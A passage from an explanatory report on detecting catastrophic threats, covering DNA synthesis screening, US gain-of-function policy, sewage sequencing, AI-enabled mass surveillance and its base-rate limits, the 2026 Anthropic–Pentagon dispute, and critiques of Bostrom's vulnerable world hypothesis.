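A national law might also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American buyers, without waiting for a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested leaving all DNA synthesis to a few closely watched providers.

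### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so no supplier sees the sequence. Regulators want screening built into the machine instead. Under the November policy, a new machine must send each requested sequence to an approved screening service and refuse the job unless the service authorises it. Limited offline use will be possible under conditions that NIST has verified. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the previous American framework also asked manufacturers to make screening a required step before synthesis. However, that framework relied much more on manufacturers' assurances.

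Companies may not want to reveal valuable sequences to an outside service, but encryption can reduce this problem. The machine scrambles the sequence before sending it, and the service compares it with a scrambled list of dangerous sequences without learning what the rest of the order contains. The service can then return a signed permission that is valid only for that job.

These checks resemble the reporting functions on AI chips and share their main weakness, which is that the owner has the machine and may try to alter it. A more immediate gap is that the policy covers only new machines, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's account. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older machines already in laboratories. Gronvall also notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.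 Even perfect screening could therefore miss an experiment that began with a natural sample.

### Restrictions on dangerous experiments

Some governments restrict the experiments themselves. The most disputed are "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability. Many are harmless, and some help scientists develop vaccines. The dispute is about those that could make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat.

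The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017 and then introduced case-by-case reviews. A broader policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at home or abroad, and for life sciences research in countries or institutions that the government considers a concern. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that work the government suspended in 2025 remains suspended until agencies have set up the new reviews.

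Enforcement starts with the scientist, who must state in writing whether a proposed project meets the definition. The university certifies the answer and the funding agency reviews it. If a project might be dangerous, an independent board examines it before any money is paid. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition must stop work at once and report the result within 24 hours.

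The board may also audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. If it audited the full 25%, and an audit detected a false statement half the time, a dishonest scientist would have a one in eight chance of being caught that way. The true chance could be much lower, since the policy sets no minimum number of audits. The policy also does not require auditors to visit the laboratory, so an audit may only compare documents. The threat of losing federal life sciences funding for up to five years may still deter universities, which have far more to lose than a single project.

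The definition of dangerous research is also hard to apply. An experiment counts as dangerous if it has a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes and could seriously harm society. Honest experts may disagree about whether an experiment meets this definition before the work begins, and a dishonest one can claim to have expected a different result. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. An earlier approach used a list of pathogens, which was easier to check but could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism.

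Outsiders can check only part of this:

| American rule | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | in force | every laboratory holding a listed pathogen | yearly totals of inspections, losses and releases |
| Policy on dangerous experiments | being introduced | institutions with federal life sciences funding | the review board's yearly report |
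| DNA screening policy | full effect in October 2027 | federally funded buyers and their suppliers | the list of approved suppliers |
| NIH biosafety policy | draft | institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | names of local safety committee members |

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a proposal to extend existing safety rules from genetic engineering to all research with biological hazards. The public can currently request reports of serious accidents under freedom of information law (NIH 2026). These reports help reveal careless laboratories, but they depend on those laboratories to report their own mistakes.

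Privately funded research is the largest gap. A university that takes federal money must report its privately funded dangerous work once a year, but the government may keep the report confidential. An institution without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. The U.S. Government policy says that stopping such work nationwide would require a new law. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but the board's main power would still be over federal funding.

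Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens, whether publicly or privately funded, and its inspectors can enter licensed laboratories. But no treaty specifically bans experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for managing such risks is voluntary, and a government that adopts it does not have to let anyone check its compliance.

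### Reading sewage and air

If a pathogen escapes, monitors may detect it in places where infected people leave traces of it, such as sewage. Most sewage programmes use a test that detects the genetic material of one known organism. Sequencing can detect a wider range of organisms. A machine reads millions or billions of short genetic fragments from a sample, whatever organism they come from, and software compares them with known sequences.

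The software can recognise a new pathogen in several ways. It can find fragments that resemble a known family of viruses without matching any member of it. It can also find fragments that join genetic material not normally found together, which can be a sign of engineering. Finally, it can look for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week, even if nobody knows what the sequence is. This method needs several samples, and the outbreak grows while they are being collected.

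Viruses are hard to detect in sewage because nearly all the genetic fragments in it come from bacteria and other harmless sources. Suppose that one fragment in ten million comes from a virus when 1% of a city's people catch it in one week. Estimates for the virus that causes COVID-19 are roughly of this size, though they vary widely between laboratories. A billion fragments would then include about 100 from the virus. If the software needs ten to raise an alarm, it can detect the virus once 0.1% of people catch it in a week, or a thousand people in a city of a million. With infections doubling every three days, the outbreak would reach that size about a month after the first case.

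Reading a billion fragments costs very roughly $1,000, so weekly sequencing would cost about $50,000 a year for one site, plus sampling and staff. Ten times as much sequencing would let the software detect an outbreak a tenth of the size. But an outbreak that doubles every three days grows tenfold in ten days, so the extra $450,000 a year would provide only ten more days of warning. Faster laboratories may be a better investment, because such an outbreak grows fivefold during each week that a sample waits.

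Existing monitoring programmes have given useful warnings about natural outbreaks. In 2022 tests of London's sewage found poliovirus before doctors had found any case of paralysis, and health officials offered children extra vaccinations. In New York State that summer, the first sign of the virus was a paralysed patient. Scientists then tested stored sewage and found that the virus had been present for months. An American programme that tests arriving air travellers reported one variant of the COVID-19 virus 43 days before any other source in the country. In 2024 sequencing found bird flu in the sewage of ten Texas cities, but it could not show whether the virus came from people, animals or discarded milk.

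Air sampling has a poorer record. Since 2003 the American BioWatch programme has drawn air through filters in more than 30 cities and tested the filters for a short list of pathogens. It has cost around $80 million a year. By 2014 it had raised 149 alarms, none of which investigators linked to an attack. Many probably came from natural relatives of the listed organisms. The programme has never had an attack to detect, so its chance of detecting one is unknown. It would also miss any pathogen not on its list.

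All these methods detect a release rather than the research that led to it, and detecting an outbreak does not identify its source. Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within weeks of the first known cases, yet almost seven years later governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group judged that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the records the group had requested.

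## Monitoring everyone

A biologist who works alone and never publishes may be invisible to satellites, gas sensors and internet scans, but probably carries a phone, pays by card and walks past cameras. Anyone trying to detect a very small project early may therefore want to watch people instead of buildings.

Evidence about people is weaker than evidence about buildings. Rows of cooling towers show that a building could run a large computing cluster, but a person's purchases and messages at most suggest what they intend. Mistakes about people also do more harm, because someone falsely suspected can lose their job or freedom, while an unnecessary inspection takes up some of a data centre's time.

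### Cameras, phones, payments and messages

Governments already have much of the equipment. *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, by Recorded Future, a security company that advises business travellers, rates 193 countries using data from 2024 to 2026 and finds a high or very high risk of abusive digital surveillance in 31. Another 39 countries have moderate or advanced capabilities but rank as low risk, because courts or other independent bodies supervise their use.

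The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, over half of them in China. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. In American government tests, the best programs find the right person among 12 million police photographs more than 99% of the time, though street cameras produce worse pictures.

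London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and compared them with lists of people it was looking for. The system raised 2,077 alerts. The police counted ten of these as false, about three per million faces scanned, and eight of the ten were for Black people.

A phone network has to track roughly where each phone is to deliver calls. Apps often record more exact positions, and some apps sell this data. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission cited a claim by the data broker Gravy Analytics that it collected over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Removing names from the data does little to protect the phones' owners. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

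Payments are almost as revealing. De Montjoye's group later found that four purchases could single out 90% of 1.1 million cardholders. Visa alone processed more than 230 billion payments in its 2024 financial year. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year. Since 2017, the UN Security Council has required every state to develop the ability to collect and analyse passengers' booking records.

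When governments monitor phone calls and messages, the rules about who operates the equipment matter as much as the technology. In the United States and Europe, a phone company normally intercepts the communications itself and passes them to the police. In Russia, according to Recorded Future, the security services control the equipment directly. They are supposed to obtain a warrant but don't have to show it to the phone company, whose staff cannot see who is being monitored. A 2025 law in Ecuador requires phone companies to give the intelligence services past and live location data without a judge's order.

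Many messaging apps now use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. An eavesdropper on the network may still learn who contacted whom and when, but not what they wrote.

### Scanning before encryption

Some governments have therefore looked for ways to have the phone check a message before encrypting it, a method known as client-side scanning. The phone calculates a short code from each picture and compares it with a list of codes for known illegal images. The code, called a perceptual hash, changes little if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. If the codes match, the app can report the picture to the company or the police. New images and written messages have no code on the list, so an AI model has to classify them.

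Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 for photographs being uploaded to its online storage. Human reviewers would check an account only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had produced unrelated pictures with identical codes, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

The European Union has argued about scanning private messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material and included encrypted messages in its scope. By late 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A temporary regulation lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, and companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft do so. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) describes a leaked proposal to remove the explicit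 protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came from Ireland, which was chairing the member states' negotiations. The German lawyers' association warned that the change could permit scanning on phones.

The talks ended without agreement on 8 December. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, writes in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* that governments wanted to make voluntary scanning of everyone's messages permanent, while the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to suspects. He adds that governments rejected an offer to keep the temporary regulation until 2028 and pass the uncontroversial parts of the law. BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* confirms that the temporary regulation still excludes encrypted messages.

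Supporters of scanning point to victims whom nobody would otherwise find. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed on the law without delay. The charity considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. At least nine governments also want companies to be able to search for new images and for adults who approach children online to abuse them.

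*Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), argues that scanning on the device can fail, that offenders can evade it and that governments or criminals can abuse it. The same software could search for political leaflets if someone changed its list of codes, and a phone's owner can't easily check what the codes represent.

By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against the European proposals. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports that they warned that perceptual hashes are "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. The researchers support the Parliament's position that a judicial authority should first identify suspects.

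The dispute is partly about two different tasks, matching known images and finding new material. Matching is easier because somebody has already decided that each image is illegal. A search for dangerous research would be much more like finding new material. With no list to match against, a model would have to distinguish a plot from biologists' ordinary conversations. WhatsApp carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. At that volume, a model that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would make ten million false flags a day.

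### Machines that read, listen and watch

Until recently, governments could collect far more information than they could examine. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, or one for every 180 people, as well as a larger number of informants. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 44 million employees. Modern agencies automated much of the collection but still needed people to listen and translate. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages in Arabic that hinted at an event the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September.

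AI models make this work much cheaper. In 2023 OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute to transcribe speech, so a million hours of calls would have cost $360,000. Paying people $20 an hour just to listen to the same calls would cost $20 million.

Monitoring text would cost even less. Suppose each of eight billion people writes 1,000 words a day, which a model would divide into about 1,300 fragments called tokens. In 2025 the cheapest commercial models charged around ten cents to read a million tokens, so reading everything would cost about $1 million a day, or $380 million a year. By comparison, the United States spends over $100 billion a year on intelligence. A government would still have to obtain the text, and a model good enough to judge it might cost many times more.

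Video remains expensive by this method. If a model needs 250 tokens per picture, processing one picture every second from each of a billion cameras would cost about $800 billion a year. One picture a minute would cost $13 billion. Simpler programs inside the cameras can select the pictures worth sending to a larger model, which would cut the cost further.

Models can also extract information that the writer or photographer meant to leave out. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues removed the obvious identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, then asked an AI agent with internet access to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, for a few dollars per person. All these users had originally linked their profiles to their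 real names, so people who take more care would probably be harder to identify.

Photographs can also reveal where they were taken. In an early version of *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 pictures, and it placed 60% of them within a mile of the true location. The same year, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs, and only a few of OpenAI's models did better than Google's ordinary image search. Both tests were small, and current models may well do better than the older ones tested.

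### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Cheap analysis was at the centre of a dispute in 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department that prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

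In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the later court opinion.

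Anthropic said that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work and accepted that the military makes military decisions. It objected that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow what Anthropic regards as mass surveillance.

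The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that no company should dictate how the military operates. On this view, an elected government and the courts decide what is lawful, and a supplier that sets its own conditions could become unreliable in a crisis.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's designations of Anthropic unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

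The September ruling was about purchasing law, so it did not settle how far the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data. A supplier's refusal also gives only limited protection, since the department can turn to another company that sets fewer conditions.

### The base-rate problem

Even if a government could lawfully collect and read everything, it would have to pick out a few dangerous people from an enormous number of innocent ones. The *base rate* is the share of real violators among everything that is monitored. Together with the detection probability and the false alarm rate, it determines how many alarms are true:

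share of alarms that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection probability and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are dangerous, a base rate of one in eight million. Suppose also that a system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 990 dangerous people and about 800,000 innocent ones, so only about 0.12% of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

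The table compares this with lower false alarm rates and with a search of 1,000 large facilities, one of which is breaking a rule. The detection probability is 99% in every case.

| Monitored | False alarm rate | Innocent flagged | Real cases flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 990 | 0.12% |
| 8 billion people | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 990 | 11% |
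| 8 billion people | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 990 | 93% |
| 1,000 facilities | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The facility search has a false alarm rate 10,000 times higher than the second search of people, yet a similar share of its alarms are true. It also leaves inspectors with about ten innocent sites to visit, rather than 8,000 innocent people to investigate. Inspectors can often determine what a facility is doing by visiting it, whereas an investigation of someone's intentions may take weeks and be inconclusive.

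A system in which 0.12% of alarms were true would still be of some use, because it would narrow eight billion people to about 801,000, of whom one in 809 is dangerous. If each case took an investigator a week, 16,000 investigators could finish the cases from a single pass in a year, and rich governments could afford that many between them. But if the system checked everyone monthly and flagged different innocent people each time, it would flag 9.6 million innocent people a year.

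European Union states run automated checks on air passengers' booking records to find terrorists and serious criminals. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that when officials reviewed the people these checks flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false matches.

London's face recognition did far better, with more than 99% of its alerts correct, but its task was easier. About one in every 1,500 faces it scanned belonged to someone on the list. The police already knew whom they were looking for, so the software only had to match faces to photographs. It could not have picked out a dangerous person whom nobody suspected. Scanning eight billion people once, even at its very low false alarm rate, would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

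### Repeated checks and better AI

A second check would nearly solve the problem if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would flag about 80 innocent people and 980 dangerous ones among the 801,000 already flagged, so more than 92% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A virologist's reading, purchases and workplace may all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. If a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first check have jobs or hobbies that also set off the second, about 80,000 innocent people would remain flagged, and only 1.2% of the alarms would be true. Talking to each person's employer might clear many of them, but that takes human time.

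Better AI could lower the false alarm rate by considering more context. For half of the alarms to be true, though, the system would have to flag only about one innocent person in eight million. Richer data might help, and Nick Bostrom has imagined an extreme version in which everyone wears a monitor. But no data can reveal a decision that somebody hasn't yet made, and some violators will behave like ordinary researchers until very late.

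Monitoring fewer people can raise the share of true alarms more than using a better model. Suppose half of the 1,000 dangerous people are among 100,000 specialists with access to certain materials. If a system with the original error rates monitored only those specialists, it would flag 495 of the 500 dangerous ones and only ten innocent ones, so 98% of its alarms would be true. It would miss the 500 dangerous people outside that group. Limiting scans to suspects, as the European Parliament wants, involves a similar trade-off.

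### Too few cases to learn from

All these calculations assume known error rates. Banks can measure how well they detect card fraud because they see many frauds, and customers soon report the ones they missed. But only a handful of private groups and individuals are known to have made serious attempts at biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to spread anthrax in 1993, had little in common with the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. A model trained on so few cases might learn the peculiarities of those people rather than traits the next attacker will share.

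Testing is just as difficult. If a system recognises all of n past cases, the lowest detection probability consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

lowest detection probability = 0.05^(1/n)

Five successes out of five therefore show only that the system detects at least 55% of such cases. To show that it detects at least 99%, it would have to catch about 300 cases without a miss. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because there are many innocent people to test. A test on three million of them without a single false alarm would show that the rate is below about one in a million, provided they really were all innocent.

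In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that automatically identifying terrorists through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. Today's models analyse text far better than the programs the committee considered, but there are still few past attackers to train them on. The known cases are also a biased sample, since they leave out anyone who was never caught. Volunteers could act out plots to provide more examples, but a system trained on these may still miss someone who is really preparing an attack.

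## Bostrom's argument for ubiquitous surveillance

A government that screened its whole population for a few dangerous people would mostly flag innocent ones, but it might accept those errors if each person it missed could destroy a city. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

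### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy.

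Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's version, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

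If Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing but didn't tell them why, few would agree, and if he told them, he would spread the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would work out why. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, but some would remain in ruins and hiding places. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

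Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

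Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the world's 8.3 billion people is more than 1.2 billion. That 15% is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. By comparison with the output threshold, world output fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

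Bostrom also describes dangers that surveillance of individuals would do little to prevent, such as a weapon that gives each of two rival states a strong reason to strike first. Those dangers call for agreements between states. Surveillance of individuals matters when one person or a small group could cause mass destruction, for example if a city-destroying bomb were extremely easy to make, or if a team of five could spend a year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

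### The freedom tag

To prevent such acts, a state would have to notice people preparing them. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and people supervise the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers how else a government might use the system.

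Bostrom estimates that if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. That percentage was slightly too low in 2019, when he published it. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2% of a world output of some $88 trillion. The claim holds if one adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, which raises 2019 output to around $135 trillion. It also roughly holds today at ordinary exchange rates, since monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost $1.16 trillion and the world produces about $120 trillion.

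At 2025 prices for the cheapest commercial AI models, the whole $140 would pay for processing one picture every six seconds from a single camera, leaving nothing for the tag, the network or the officers. Prices have been falling quickly, and a simple program inside the tag could discard most pictures, so cost may not remain an obstacle.

The officers would cost less than the computing. If the AI referred each person to an officer for a five-minute review once a month, the reviews would take 8.3 billion hours a year. That is full-time work for about 4.6 million officers, and paying each of them $20,000 a year would add $11 to the yearly cost per person monitored.

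Bostrom suggests that the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But a state would save this money only if it used the tags against ordinary crime, and his argument about devastation supports surveillance only for acts that almost everybody condemns.

### Five premises

The case for building such a system rests on five claims:

1. Some technology will let a few people devastate civilisation.
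2. Some people would use it.
3. Narrower measures would not stop them.
4. Surveillance of everyone, with fast interception, would stop them.
5. The dangers of that surveillance are smaller than the dangers it prevents.

Bostrom does not assert all five. He leaves open whether the technology exists and whether surveillance would do more good than harm overall. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Critics often write as if he had recommended the freedom tag outright. That reading is understandable, because his summary for policymakers says that a general defence against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

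### Whether such a technology exists

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls such technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions for immense destruction. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such recipes are extremely unlikely to turn up. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly world without arguing for it.

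Nielsen's best illustration is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and set the planet's surface alight. Until then, the inhabitants would have found the idea absurd. He admits he has not done the detailed calculations.

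On the other side is humanity's long record of harmless or survivable inventions. Suppose it has made 200 million discoveries, roughly the number of patents and scientific papers, without drawing a black ball. If every discovery carried the same risk, this record would imply with 95% confidence that the risk was below one in 67 million per discovery. Scientists now publish some three million papers a year, so the record is still compatible with a risk of about 4% a year. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might have nobody left to count its discoveries. Neither the record nor the magnesium planet comes close to settling the question, which supports Bostrom's decision to leave it open.

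### How many people would use it

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that very few people want a global catastrophe. Many terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of government, and can sometimes be bargained with. Those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer still, and probably less competent and less well connected. An attacker also needs the knowledge and the means, so only some of the people with murderous wishes are dangerous.

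Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred. Today that would be over 8,300 people. He points out that al-Qaeda and the cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But two organisations are weak evidence that there are thousands of such people, and he gives no calculation for his figure.

How much the number of willing people matters depends on the weapon. If each easy bomb killed a million people, it would take about 1,250 bombs, or one bomber in every 6.6 million people, to reach Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of humanity. (Famine and economic collapse would lower the number of bombs needed.) If only one person in 100 million were willing, 83 bombs would kill 83 million people, about as many as died in the Second World War but well below the threshold. If one release of a pathogen could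 kill billions, a single willing person would be enough, and Brewer's objection would be much weaker.

Another response is to reduce the number of people willing to cause mass destruction. Bostrom doubts that this would help much and estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, so he treats the number needed as equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. From one attacker to 10,000, there are four such ranges. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of one range (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or 7.5% of the total.

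The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that surveillance could raise the number. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković argues that if expanding surveillance leads to totalitarian rule, it could radicalise more people like her, and governments would respond with still more surveillance.

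Repression could plausibly radicalise people, but a novel is not evidence of how often this happens. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of willing attackers would change the risk by only about 7.5%. Repression would have to radicalise a very large number of people before this effect alone cancelled the benefit of a working surveillance system.

### Whether narrower measures would be enough

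Many defenders of technological progress expect protective inventions to keep pace with dangerous ones. Better vaccines, masks and air filters could make an engineered pathogen survivable, and a richer society can afford more of them. On this view, faster research is safer because it produces defences sooner.

A defence protects people only after someone has manufactured and distributed it. Suppose scientists invent a defence ten years after a weapon, and it takes another five years to reach everybody. Doubling the pace of research would cut the exposed period from 15 years to ten, but faster research alone could never bring it below five years. Faster research would also bring the next weapon sooner. A defence also has to work everywhere, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

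Bostrom would rather change the order in which inventions arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a smaller and cheaper process would make secret bomb programmes easier but benefit nuclear power only slightly. A government could get this wrong, since firms with peaceful plans are the most likely to obey such a ban. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

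Ćirković thinks governments could choose more wisely if researchers first mapped the possible technologies and how each depends on others. A good mechanic, he says, does not need to know every part of a car, only what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. Researchers might similarly identify the technologies Bostrom calls black balls and avoid developing them.

Such a map might itself be dangerous, because an attacker could use it to find the easiest route to mass destruction. Nielsen warns that naming such a technology may be almost enough to bring it about, and notes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of leading AI companies. A map drawn in secret would be safer, but outsiders could not check it.

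Whether narrower measures are enough therefore depends on the technology. Inspectors can still monitor fissile material and AI chips instead of people, though tracking chips will become less informative as algorithms improve. Dangerous biology is harder to monitor this way than either, but easier than the easily made bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment.

### Whether surveillance would catch them in time

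Bostrom accepts that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is and whether it looks different from innocent behaviour. His own example, a bomb made from glass, metal and batteries, does badly on all three. These materials are in every home, and people handle them all day. If someone could assemble the bomb in ten minutes, and the AI and an officer together took three minutes to recognise it, the police would have seven minutes to arrive. Emergency responses take about that long in many cities and far longer in most rural areas.

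The system would also have to be extremely reliable. If 8,300 people each tried to destroy a city, stopping 99% of them would leave 83 ruined cities. If any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions, the system would need about a 99.9987% chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. With ten attackers, about 99% would be enough. Brewer's point about numbers therefore applies here too. An imperfect system would be more useful if there were fewer attackers, but so would an imperfect set of narrower measures.

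Gaps in coverage do similar damage. If 1% of humanity, or 83 million people, went without tags, 83 of them would be willing to attack at Bostrom's rate. One country that refused to join could leave such a gap, as could an exemption for soldiers and officials, who are more likely than most people to have access to weapons. Brewer also worries that a system that appeared to work would make people neglect other defences, so that one failure would do more damage.

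Surveillance seems more promising against a five-person team that needs a year to make a pathogen. Officers would have many chances to notice something over a year, and specialised laboratory work looks less like daily life than handling a battery does. But such a team would also need equipment and materials, and narrower measures work best against projects that need these.

### Tyranny, capture and dissent

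Bostrom concedes that the same system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular views. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took it over, there might be no other country left as an example of a different way to live.

Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government that killed the same share of its subjects would exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A civilisation might recover from losing 15% of its people, but a tyranny with freedom tags might never end. Nobody has reliable estimates of how surveillance would change either risk, but suppose a system lowered the chance of devastation this century by ten percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five. The system would be worth building only if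 permanent tyranny were less than twice as bad as devastation, and many people would judge it far worse than that.

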